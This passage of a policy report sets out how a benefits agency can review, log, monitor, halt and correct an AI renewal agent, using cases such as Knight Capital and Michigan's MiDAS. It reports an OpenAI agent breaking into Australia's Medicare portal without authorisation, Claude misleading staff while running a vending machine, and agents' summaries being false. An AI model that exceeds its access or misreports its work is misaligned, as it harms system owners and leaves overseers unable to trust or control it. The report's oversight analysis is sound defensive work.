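Doctronic's pilot has already changed. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding screening questions and physician visits for patients on blood thinners. HealthDay reports that the state has dropped two drugs from the list. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and the other hopes to add drugs. Changes to the company's plan need the state's written approval, but the agreement does not require a changed model to go through full review again.

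This does little harm while a physician approves every renewal, but it could make the count towards 250 misleading. If Doctronic tuned its AI after 200 patients, only the last 50 would test the new version. Even if the AI made no errors in those 50 cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%.

In August 2026, the Urban Institute, a research organisation, published *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) for state and local agencies. The playbook includes types of change, and how each is reviewed, in an agency's governance of agents. Small teams may not meet every goal, so it asks them to document what they leave out, explain why and plan to close the gap. An agency that skipped a re-review after a minor change could do the same, which would give an auditor a record to check if the change turned out not to be minor.

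The example agency could use this review path:

| Change | Example | What goes back to full review |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor replaces the model that reads documents | Every case, after a test on closed cases |
| Tool or data source | The agent gets access to another agency's wage file | Every case that uses it |
| Rule or instruction | Staff change how the agent treats undated pay stubs | Every case the instruction affects |
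| Population | A new county joins, or a large employer changes its pay stubs | Cases from that group |
| Wording only | The agency's phone number changes in a letter | None, but someone checks the letter |

The vendor might not regard all of these as changes. A new pay-stub layout, for example, does not change the software, but it gives the agent documents that nobody has tested it on. The agency needs its own staff to report such changes and a contract that requires the vendor to report the rest.

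Re-review takes fairly little staff time if the agency prepares for it. At its normal speed, the agent could rerun 299 closed cases in about 24 minutes, and software could compare the results with the known outcomes. The team would then review 299 new cases, which would take 60 staff hours, less than a third of the team's day. Even with a new model every month, re-review would take under 2% of the team's time, though checking rare groups separately would add to it.

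Suddenly replacing the model for all cases would force the agency to return to full review at once, adding 5,040 renewals a day to the queue. The contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the old version available for at least a few weeks after a new one arrives, so that it can handle most renewals while people review everything the new one does. If the vendor has to withdraw the old version immediately, perhaps because of a security fault, the agency will need enough caseworkers to handle the most urgent renewals themselves.

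## Checking, stopping and undoing while the agent runs

A release test measures the agent only on the cases that people reviewed. If an employer changes its pay stubs the following week and the agent starts making wrong decisions, staff have to notice the errors, prevent more and correct those already made. All three tasks require a good record of what the agent did.

### What each step must record

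A reviewer should be able to reconstruct any renewal from its log without asking the agent or the vendor. For each step, the log needs the inputs, the rule or instruction applied, the tool called, the model version and the result. It should also keep the value that the result replaced, in case staff have to undo the step. For a household with a fortnightly pay stub of $620, two of the eight entries might look like this:

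| Field | Step 3, documents | Step 5, income |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Stored image of the pay stub | $620, marked weekly, from step 3 |
| Rule or instruction | Document instructions, version 7 | Multiply weekly pay by 4.3 |
| Tool called | Document reader | Income calculator |
| Model version | Renewal agent, version 4 | None, ordinary software does the sum |
| Result | $620 a week | $2,666 a month |
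| Value replaced | None | $1,333, from the last renewal |

The reading at step 3 is wrong, although the calculation at step 5 is correct. A reviewer can see the error within a minute by opening the image. The version numbers let staff list every other case that the same model and instructions handled. The log has to hold a copy of each input, because a link to another agency's wage file shows the file's current contents, which may have changed since the agent read it.

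The agent's own summary is a poor substitute. "Income has risen to $2,666 a month, above the limit" would match the saved figures and hide the misreading. A summary can also be false. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine, misled staff and at one point proposed to deliver products in person.

Rerunning a disputed case doesn't reliably show what happened the first time, since the agent may give a different answer. The software that connects the agent to its tools should therefore log each step as it happens and store the log where neither the agent nor the vendor can edit it.

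At the example agency, the log would grow by 48,000 entries a day. These would include copies of pay stubs and wage records, so the log needs the same privacy protection as the case files. To test the log, someone outside the benefits unit could pick ten cases a month and try to reconstruct them from it alone.

### The Medicare portal: a record that nobody read for weeks

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password.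 It then read internal files and created a small test file.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
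| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the intrusion by searching billions of past runs, so it already had the records it needed. But it began that search only after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. It then took another four weeks to report what it had found, and it sent the report to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The Australian government didn't notice the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation would examine why.

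The harm was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The incident shows how long a fault can last when people look for it only afterwards, but not how often a benefits agent makes mistakes, because this agent was doing research for its developer. Over a 54-day delay, or about 38 working days, the example agency's pay-stub fault would affect more than 6,800 people.

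Detection can be much faster when software watches the agent as it works. OpenAI's strategy chief told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its tests in real time, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). He said this had let OpenAI notify New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours. The improvement is plausible, but this is the company's account of its own remedy.

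Australia plans to make such reports compulsory. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a proposed regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government's statement gave no deadline, according to Infobae, but a US state can set one in its contracts now. The example agency might require its vendor to telephone a staffed desk within 24 hours of finding a fault and send a written copy by email.

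### Reading a sample every day

Each day, the agency can look for faults itself by reading some of the cases the agent decided that day. Software should pick the cases as soon as the agent finishes them, so that neither the agent nor the staff can influence the choice.

Only a random sample of all cases directly estimates the overall error rate. Faults that end benefits will appear more often in a sample of decisions to reduce or end a benefit. A fault that affects a small group, such as households with farm income, may not show up for days unless the agency samples that group separately.

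The table assumes that reviewers notice 62% of the errors they read, as in the seeded-error test. The small-group fault affects half the renewals in a group that has 60 a day. Both faults cause wrong denials.

| Daily sample | Staff hours | Pay-stub errors noticed a day | Small-group errors noticed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random cases | 20 | About 2 | About 1 every three days |
| 100 denials | 20 | About 14 | About 3 |
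| 20 cases from each of two small groups | 8 | None, unless a group includes the employer's staff | About 6, on days when the sample includes the group |

Together these samples take a quarter of the team's time. If the agency has ten small groups and checks two a day, it will reach each group once a week, so a fault could run for several days before its group is checked. An agency that already approves every denial in advance, as in the Medicaid rule described earlier, can drop the second sample. But its team has only nine spare hours a day, and it would need about three more reviewers to check the other two samples.

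Reviewers can recognise a fault much more easily from fourteen similar mistakes than from two. They should record the step where each error began, the type of document and its source, such as the employer. Software can then count matching corrections every two hours and alert a supervisor when there are three.

One day's random sample is too small to estimate the error rate. With 7.7% of cases faulty, reviewers would notice about five errors in 100 cases on average, but anything from one to nine would be normal. After a month, or 2,100 cases, staff can estimate the share of cases in which reviewers notice an error to within about one percentage point. Dividing that share by the catch rate gives an estimate of the true error rate. If staff added the extra denials to the sample, they would need to give them less weight, because denials would make up more than half of the sample but are only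 a tenth of the agent's work.

### An automatic stop on the hourly count

An automatic stop is a rule in ordinary software that halts the agent when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. It can react within hours because the software only has to count. For the example agency, a natural choice is the number of denials the agent proposes each hour, whether or not a reviewer later approves them.

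If 10% of renewals normally end in a denial, the agency should expect 75 an hour. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of:

√(750 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 8.2

Three standard deviations above 75 is just under 100, so the agency sets the limit at 100.

| Denial rate | Expected denials an hour | Chance that an hour reaches 100 | Average time until the stop | Wrong denials by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
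| 10% (normal) | 75 | 0.2% | About four false alarms a year | None |
| 11% | 82.5 | 2.6% | 38 hours, or nearly five working days | About 290 |
| 13% | 97.5 | 41% | About two and a half hours | About 55 |

The pay-stub fault raises the denial rate to 13%. With the stop, the fault would cause about 55 wrong denials on average, compared with 900 if the agency reviewed the agent's work weekly. The fault would still have a 1.5% chance of running for a whole day without triggering the stop.

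A rise to 11% is much harder to detect, because most hours still look normal. The agency can find it sooner with a cumulative sum test, which adds up small excesses. Each hour, the software adds the number of denials minus 79 to a running total that cannot fall below zero, and it halts the agent if the total reaches 41. A normal hour, with 75 denials, moves the total back towards zero. At an 11% denial rate, the total grows by 3.5 an hour on average. The test would detect the fault in about 12 hours, after about 90 wrong denials, and would raise roughly three false alarms a year. It would take about three hours to catch the pay-stub fault, so the agency has good reason to run both tests.

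These figures assume that the normal rate stays at 10%. If it rises to 11% on some days, perhaps at the end of the month, each of those days has nearly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm. The agency should set the expected rate from its own past data, separately for each programme and time of the month. A person should approve any change to the limit, because a limit that adjusts automatically to recent counts will also adjust to a fault that develops slowly, and so fail to catch it.

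A stop based on the number of denials would catch almost no wrong approvals. If the agent halved the income of the same 3% of households, denials would fall only from 75 to about 73 an hour. The agency therefore needs to count something more directly tied to the fault, such as households whose income appears to have halved since their last renewal. If this normally happens in 1% of renewals, or 7.5 an hour, the agency would expect one or two false alarms a year with a limit of 18. The fault would raise the count to about 30 an hour, and the stop would usually trip within 40 minutes, after about 14 wrong results. Because staff have to think of such counts in advance, several simple ones are safer than a single elaborate one.

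### What happened to Knight Capital

Stock trading firms have needed automatic limits for longer than benefits offices have. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million after its software flooded the market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in a 2013 order.

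A technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last one, where the new instructions activated a function the firm had stopped using years earlier. The function kept sending orders because it didn't register that the customer orders had already been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correct servers, which caused the old function to run on those servers too.

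The account that built up these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The example agency would make the same mistake if reaching its limit of 100 denials only turned a number red on a dashboard. It would repeat Knight's other error if it restored an earlier version of the agent before halting the current one.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, was already in force. It requires brokers that send orders to an exchange to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds preset financial limits, appears to duplicate another order, or has an implausible size or price. The broker alone must directly control these checks, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

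A state could copy most of this. Its own staff, not the vendor, would set the limits, software would enforce them before step 8, and the deputy director would sign off on them each year. But a trading firm can check an order's size against a known limit, while no simple number shows that a household's income is wrong. Knight also bore its own losses and could see them within minutes. A benefits agency's errors fall on households, many of which will never report them. Stopping is also harder for the agency, because halting a SNAP renewal can leave a family without food, whereas a trading firm that halts its system loses business.

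### Holding decisions before they take effect

A hold period is a fixed delay between an agent's decision and the moment it takes effect. It lets staff cancel wrong decisions that they discover in time. If the fault runs for *T* hours before the stop and the hold lasts *H* hours, the number of people harmed is:

wrong decisions per hour × (*T* − *H*), or none if *H* is longer than *T*

Suppose the example agency holds every denial for two working days (16 hours). The pay-stub fault normally trips the stop in two and a half hours, so staff could cancel all 55 wrong denials before any household lost money. The smaller fault takes 38 hours to trip the hourly limit. By then, the wrong denials from the first 22 hours would have taken effect and harmed about 165 people, whereas the cumulative test would usually trip the stop before anyone was harmed.

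Staff need an easy way to select every held decision that used the same employer's pay stubs and withdraw them together. Letters about these decisions must be held too, because a household that receives one may panic or stop buying medicine even if its benefit never changes.

Federal rules already delay some decisions. SNAP and Medicaid agencies must generally give at least ten days' notice before they reduce or end a benefit, though Medicaid allows shorter notice in cases of probable fraud. Ten calendar days include at least six working days, unless there is a public holiday. An agency can use that time to finish its sampling, compare corrections and withdraw faulty decisions. The notice period gives reviewers more time but doesn't reduce their work. It also starts only when the agency sends the letter, so a short hold before sending is still useful.

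The notice rules don't cover first-time denials, because the applicant has no benefit to continue. They usually don't protect a household whose SNAP benefit ends at renewal either, since its certification period has run out. The example agency would have to create its own hold for these decisions and start the cases early enough to finish on time. The hold should be short for applicants in urgent need, as some are entitled to SNAP benefits within seven days.

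Holding approvals is harder on households, because people who qualify have to wait. A hold of one working day would be a reasonable start for continued benefits with a week or more left to run. When a benefit is about to expire, the agency could skip the hold and check that case before others.

### Adding a second AI as a monitor

A second AI system can read every case at the agent's speed and flag those that look wrong. People can't read that fast, and the count of denials doesn't show which individual cases are wrong. In the Anthropic study described earlier, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers refused.

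But detection is imperfect, and false alarms take up reviewers' time. Suppose the monitor classifies 92.3% of cases correctly, the same share as the agent, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Of the 460 faulty renewals a day, it would flag about 425 and miss about 35. It would also flag about 425 correct renewals. Reviewing all 850 flags would take 170 hours, nearly all the time the team has in a day.

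If half the agent's errors also mislead the monitor, the monitor will miss 230 faulty cases a day instead of 35. This could easily happen if both systems use the same model, or if the monitor relies on the agent's summary. The monitor should receive the household's original documents and the saved values, and preferably use a different company's model. A different model can still misread the same blurred scan or follow the same hidden instruction in an uploaded file.

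The agency can measure this overlap by testing the monitor on closed cases that the agent got wrong, rather than on planted errors, which may be easier to detect.

A repeat of the vending-machine experiment gives some idea of how much a second system can help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Anthropic used improved models and better oversight tools, including another AI agent that acted as chief executive. Performance improved substantially in Anthropic's offices, though the newer models may explain some of the improvement. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

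A monitor is most useful if it can hold a case or trip the automatic stop but can't approve anything. It may then delay some cases by mistake, but it can't wrongly approve one and so remove the check it was meant to provide. The agency should also keep reading its random sample, including cases the monitor didn't flag, to see what it misses.

### Who can stop the agent, and who does its work

Any reviewer on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. Restarting it should require the deputy director and someone outside the benefits unit, who would confirm that staff have found the cause and tested the repair. Stopping should be easier than restarting because an unnecessary stop does little harm. Four false alarms a year, at two hours each, would delay about 6,000 renewals, or one day's work. Reviewers will hesitate if managers criticise them for false alarms, so the agency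 should promise not to penalise them for stopping the agent in good faith.

A complete stop is often unnecessary. If only denials have risen, the software can block denials and let the agent continue other households' benefits. If staff can trace the fault to one employer, they can hold only the cases with that employer's pay stubs. If nobody knows the cause, staff should halt everything. Any stop has to work from outside the agent, for example by withdrawing its login and closing the queue for letters and payments. Cases in progress should freeze before step 8, each marked with the steps the agent had finished.

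NASCIO also advises states to set clear limits on how long an agent can operate without oversight. At the example agency, the agent could stop at 1 p.m. unless a supervisor confirmed that reviewers had read the morning's sample. A staff shortage would then slow the agent instead of leaving it running unwatched.

While the agent is off, the 30 reviewers can process renewals themselves. If a full renewal takes 45 minutes, they can complete 260 a day, or about 4% of the agent's volume, so they should start with the SNAP benefits that expire soonest. They should leave most Medicaid renewals for later because that coverage continues in the meantime. If the agency normally finishes every renewal at least ten working days before the benefit ends, a three-day stop should not cut anybody off.

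Three days without the agent would leave a backlog of about 17,000 renewals. Running the agent for 12 hours a day instead of eight would clear it in about six days, but the extra 3,000 renewals a day would include 300 more proposed denials. Reviewing those would take another 60 staff hours a day, which the team doesn't have. The agency would have to catch up more slowly or bring in other trained staff.

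### What the agency can't undo

After a stop, staff should correct the affected cases individually, using the replaced values in the log, and add a new entry for each correction so that the original mistake stays visible. If the pay-stub fault had run for five days, restoring the whole database to the day before the fault would erase 30,000 renewals to correct 900. It would also remove changes caseworkers had made in the meantime, such as a new address.

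Correcting the database repairs only part of the harm:

| Action | What staff can reverse | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a wrong income figure | The figure, if nothing else has used it | Decisions in other programmes that relied on it |
| Merging two households' files | The merger, if the log shows which document came from which household | Private information that one household may have seen about the other |
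| Sending a wrong letter | Its legal effect, with a second letter | Worry, missed treatment, or a household that gives up |
| Ending a benefit | The missed payments | Late rent, debt or skipped meals |
| Paying too much | Future payments | Money the household has already spent |
| Deleting a document | The file, if a backup exists | A gap in the evidence if there is no backup |

Data is harder to correct once it has left the agency. If the agent misreads a pay stub and sends the wrong income figure to the child-care office on Monday, that office may reduce a subsidy on Tuesday and pass the figure to a school-meals programme on Wednesday. The log must show every organisation that received a value, and the data-sharing agreements should require each one to act on corrections. Otherwise the agency could correct its own record, reopen the case and pay what it owes, while the household kept losing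 money elsewhere because of the same error.

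## Giving affected people notice, appeal and correction

A household usually knows its income better than the agency does, so it may spot a misread pay stub that reviewers, samples and automatic stops have all missed. But it has to learn which figure the agency used while there is still time to object. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that left many people without the chance to object in time.

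### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a debt

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, opened to claimants in October 2013. It followed fixed rules, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But it could take a case through a whole decision chain:

1. Flag: it compared employers' wage reports with claimants' records and marked any discrepancy.
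2. Questionnaire: it asked the claimant to explain, allowing 10 days for an online reply or 14 days by post.
3. Finding: if no answer came in time, it recorded intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even when the claimant indicated that any mistake was innocent.
4. Notice: it issued letters demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. Collection: if nobody appealed within 30 days, it added interest and sent requests to intercept the person's tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

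The first step had a serious fault because employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility depended on what a person earned each week. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in another opinion that MiDAS could spread a quarter's income evenly over all its weeks, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. If someone earned $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine weeks, MiDAS would count $200 of unreported pay in each of those nine weeks.

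Khadija Cole's case shows how large the resulting debts could be. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week for 13 weeks, and demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay $18,824 in penalties. She testified that she first learned of this when a statement of debt arrived more than a year later. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case is better evidence about the penalties and notices than about whether the finding was wrong.

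Some of the notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and others went to old addresses. One claimant, Michelle Davison, gave the agency her new address after a letter came back undelivered, but the agency never sent the questionnaire again. Two of the letters had the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency thought the error was intentional or mentioned that people with good cause could appeal late.

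Appealing on time didn't always help. Grant Bauserman objected online to a demand for $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Michigan's unemployment agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway, although its software should have blocked collection while his objection was open. Three months later the agency reviewed what he had sent, declared its findings void and then returned the money.

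### What the error rates describe

The fraud cases from this period involved 49,910 people, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The unemployment agency itself put the number wrongly accused at about 40,000, as Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reported. Accounts of MiDAS often quote a single error rate, but the published rates cover different groups of cases:

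| Group of cases | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings the state did not uphold |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn from the hearings queue in 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| Decided by computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer alone and never appealed, final review (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator, and never appealed (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

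The first row comes from FOX 17 (2015) and the second from the Associated Press (2017). In most of the cases reversed in the final review, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. The reversals are therefore strong evidence of false fraud findings, but they don't mean that all these people were entitled to every payment.

The last row matters most for supervision because investigators were involved in those cases, yet the state later reversed 44% of the findings. The court found that staff could apply the same rules as MiDAS, including the rule that silence meant fraud. A person who followed that rule correctly would still have reached a false finding.

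### How the fault came to light

The system decided fraud cases automatically for 22 months, although people noticed signs of trouble well before it stopped. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that fraud cases had risen sharply around the time the unemployment agency introduced the new system. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, said he had advised against the automated fraud rules but his advice "went unheeded".

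The agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The US Department of Labor warned her the next month that an automated system may not make these decisions. Michigan took two more years to finish reviewing the cases.

People in other states have also had to wait for someone outside the agency to find a fault. In Arkansas, an algorithm began setting home-care hours in 2016, and many disabled people lost hours of care. More than a year later, their lawyers' challenge revealed that the software mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy. The state had heard complaints one at a time without finding the error.

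A Medicaid fault in 2023 was discovered faster. When states resumed renewals that spring, some systems checked eligibility for whole households instead of for each person, so children could lose coverage even though they still qualified. In August, about five months after renewals resumed, federal officials told states to look for the problem. By late September, about 30 states had reported it, and officials expected nearly half a million people to regain coverage. Those people didn't have to appeal individually, because officials treated the fault as one problem with a list of affected people.

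### What a notice must contain

Federal Medicaid rules already require a notice to state the planned action, the specific reasons, the regulation behind it and the right to a hearing. In an eight-step decision chain, "income over the limit" describes only step 6, and a household can't tell from it whether the agency got the pay, the household size or the arithmetic wrong. An agency could still argue that it is a sufficient reason.

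A useful notice identifies the step that decided the case, meaning the earliest one where a different value would have changed the result. Ordinary software can search for that step by rerunning the calculation with other plausible values, such as the income from the last renewal. If two values would each have caused the denial on its own, the notice should list both. It should take these values from the log, not from the agent's own summary.

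Suppose the example agency sends a notice on 12 May to the household whose fortnightly pay stub of $620 the agent read as weekly. The programme's income limit in this example is $1,800 a month. A poor notice would say:

> We have processed your Medicaid renewal. Your coverage will end on 31 May because your income is above the programme limit. We based this decision on information in our records. You have the right to appeal by 10 August.

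Every sentence is accurate about what the agency did, but the household can't see the mistake. A usable notice would say:

> **Your Medicaid coverage will end on 31 May. Please check the pay figure below.** We calculated your household's income as $2,666 a month. The limit is $1,800. We used your pay stub dated 24 April (copy enclosed), which shows $620. Our software read this as **one week's pay**. If it covers two weeks, your income is about $1,333 a month and you still qualify. Call or text the number below, or tick "two weeks" on the enclosed card. We can check the pay stub we already have, so you don't need to send it again. If another figure is wrong, tell us which one and an eligibility worker will check it. You can ask for a hearing by 10 August. If you ask before 31 May, your coverage will continue until the hearing decision. If this letter reached you late, ask anyway and tell us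 why. An eligibility worker, J. Ortiz, approved this decision on 11 May.

If dishonest people learn from the second notice which answer restores their coverage, the reviewer can still compare their answer with the pay stub or ask the employer. A more practical risk is that people won't read a longer letter, so the disputed figure belongs near the top. Before using the letter, the agency could test it on 30 people by planting an error in the pay figure and counting how many find the error and know how to correct it.

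The notice also has to reach the person. If a letter comes back, the agency should stop the deadline and have staff try a phone number or another address. It should do the same when a message in an online account goes unopened and the person no longer receives the benefit. If 4% of 500 daily notices come back, staff will have 20 households to trace, which would take just over three hours a day at ten minutes each.

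### Why individual appeals don't supervise an agent

Suppose the pay-stub fault causes 180 wrong denials a day for 20 working days, affecting 3,600 people. If 5% of them appeal and all win, the agency corrects 180 decisions. The other 3,420 wrong denials, 95% of the total, stand even though every appeal succeeded.

The 5% is close to the figure in Michigan, where about 7% of the fraud cases in the state's final count, or 4,955, had gone through appeals. The state later reviewed its findings and reversed roughly 44,000 that nobody had appealed, nearly nine times the number of cases resolved on appeal.

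Appeals also divide the evidence among judges. If ten judges hear the 180 cases over several months, each sees about 18, mixed in with other disputes. A judge can normally correct the case in front of them but not query the agency's log or change the agent's instructions. A judge who suspects a pattern may have nobody to report it to.

The agency shouldn't treat the reversal rate as the agent's error rate. People who appeal may have stronger cases or more help than those who don't, and they may bring new facts. Judges changed 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016, and the agency pointed out that hearings often produce information it had never received. For each reversal, the agency should check whether the decision was already wrong based on the documents it held.

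### Reopening every case with the same cause

When one household wins an appeal because the agent misread its employer's pay stub, the income figures for other households with the same kind of pay stub are probably wrong too, whether or not they appealed. The agency can use the log to find these households, which have no way to find one another. If it leaves their decisions in place, it is knowingly withholding benefits from people who qualify.

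This is the basis for a duty to search for and reopen all cases that share a cause. The duty also fits the due process balance described earlier, because the households may lose a great deal, the risk of error is high and the search places little burden on the agency. Courts have not established the duty as a general rule. State law may also make a decision final once the appeal deadline passes, so an agency needs written authority to reopen cases on its own initiative.

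At the example agency, the search could work as follows:

1. Staff define the cause using the log, for example "version 4 of the agent read this employer's pay stub as weekly".
2. Software lists every case that matches and blocks any pending denial, letter or collection.
3. Reviewers check the disputed value in each case.
4. The agency restores benefits, sends corrected notices and tells other offices that received the wrong figure.
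5. Staff read a sample of similar cases outside the list, in case another employer uses the same layout.

Because reviewers need to check only the pay period, each case might take three minutes. All 3,600 would then take 180 hours, less than one day's work for the 30 reviewers. Full reviews at 12 minutes each would take 720 hours, or nearly four days' work for the same reviewers.

Staff have to define the cause of an error broadly enough to cover everyone affected. Michigan first reviewed the cases that MiDAS had decided alone, and only later extended the review to cases that staff had also worked on (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). If it had stopped after the first group, about 9,900 false findings would have remained.

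Reopening cases may also reveal that some people received too much. SNAP rules generally require states to seek repayment even when the agency caused the error, so a search meant to repair harm could leave some households with new debts. A person should approve every correction that leaves a household worse off, and the household should get a new notice and right to appeal.

### Using appeals to find faults

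Appeals can warn an agency about a fault if staff record why people object. Each record should include the disputed step, the type of document, its source and the version of the agent. When an appeal reverses a decision, staff should also record whether the file was already wrong or the person brought new facts. A monthly reversal rate for each reason is much more useful than a single overall rate.

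Counting appeals by reason also detects faults sooner. Suppose 5% of the example agency's 500 normal daily adverse actions lead to an appeal, or 25 a day, and three of those dispute how the agent read a pay stub. The fault adds nine pay-stub appeals a day. The rise in total appeals from 25 to 34 could easily be chance, but the rise in pay-stub appeals from three to 12 almost certainly isn't. If ten pay-stub appeals in a day triggered the automatic stop, the agency would expect a false alarm about once in three and a half years. The fault would usually trigger the stop on the first or second day of the higher rate.

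The trigger should count appeals when people file them, because a judge may take months to decide. Even then, if people take ten working days to receive the letter and respond, the fault will have reached 1,800 households by the time appeals start to arrive. The hourly count of denials described earlier would normally stop the same fault in two and a half hours. Appeals are more useful for finding faults that no internal count was designed to find, such as unnecessary document requests. Quick corrections by phone or card should also count towards the trigger, since many people will choose them over a hearing.

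**Staffing the hearings.** If an agency speeds up its decisions but not its hearings, the backlog shifts to appeals, where people may be waiting without benefits. If the example agency handled 800 renewals a day before it had an agent, and made adverse decisions at the same rate, it would have received about three appeals a day. Two hearing officers who each decided three cases a day could keep up. At 6,000 renewals a day, the agency would receive 25 appeals, 19 more than the two officers could decide, and the backlog would grow by about 400 cases a month.

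The agency can calculate how many adverse actions its hearing office can support:

maximum adverse actions a day = hearings decided a day ÷ share of people who appeal

With two officers, the limit is 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120 adverse actions a day. To take 500 a day, the agency would need nine officers. Clearer notices may prompt more people to appeal, although quick corrections should settle some disputes before a hearing. The agency should therefore recalculate the limit after it changes its notices, and lower the agent's daily cap on denials if hearings fall behind.

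### Who should pay for the errors

Restoring a benefit doesn't compensate someone for late rent fees or a bankruptcy. In Michigan, claimants tried to recover such losses from the state, its officials and its contractors.

In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The ruling concerned whether the claim could proceed, so the court did not decide whether the allegations were true. Two of the dissenting justices argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages.

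The state announced a $20 million settlement on 20 October 2022. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). This allowed payments to begin, more than ten years after MiDAS started. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the agency had wrongly accused would share the money. The settlement covered people who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard.

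People in other states may have no such claim. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts the Michigan ruling with a US Supreme Court decision that nearly eliminated damages claims brought directly under the federal constitution without authorisation from Congress.

Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted this immunity to the former director and to Geskey in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly found such a procedure inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices were unconstitutional.

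Immunity makes it harder to hold a careless official responsible, but without it, the wrong person could be held personally liable. Geskey said he had warned against the fraud rules, but he later drafted the agency's defence of automatic decisions. Officials who expect to be held liable for an agency's choices may avoid joining the project or putting their concerns in writing.

Fast Enterprises configured most of MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project. Both vendors argued that the agency controlled the rules, but the trial court found enough evidence that they had contributed to the harm to let the claims against them continue. Those claims were still pending at the time of the 2023 appeal ruling. CSG had recommended averaging earnings when better information was missing. It had also recommended that an examiner review each decision, which the agency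 did not require. Under CSG's plan, however, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software.

A contract can settle much of this before anything goes wrong. The vendor should pay for faults it controls, such as a model change it didn't announce, and the agency should pay for faults in its own instructions. The contract should also require the vendor to preserve logs and help reopen cases, whoever caused the fault. Limits on liability need particular care. If 3,600 households each had $150 in late fees, compensation would come to $540,000. With the vendor's liability capped at $400,000, the agency would have to pay at least $140,000.

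The main objection to liability is that it would deter useful automation. Vendors might raise prices or refuse to bid, and officials might keep a slow manual process whose delays also hurt people but rarely lead to lawsuits. This is a serious concern for an agency that already misses its deadlines. The cases described here don't show how strong the deterrent effect would be.

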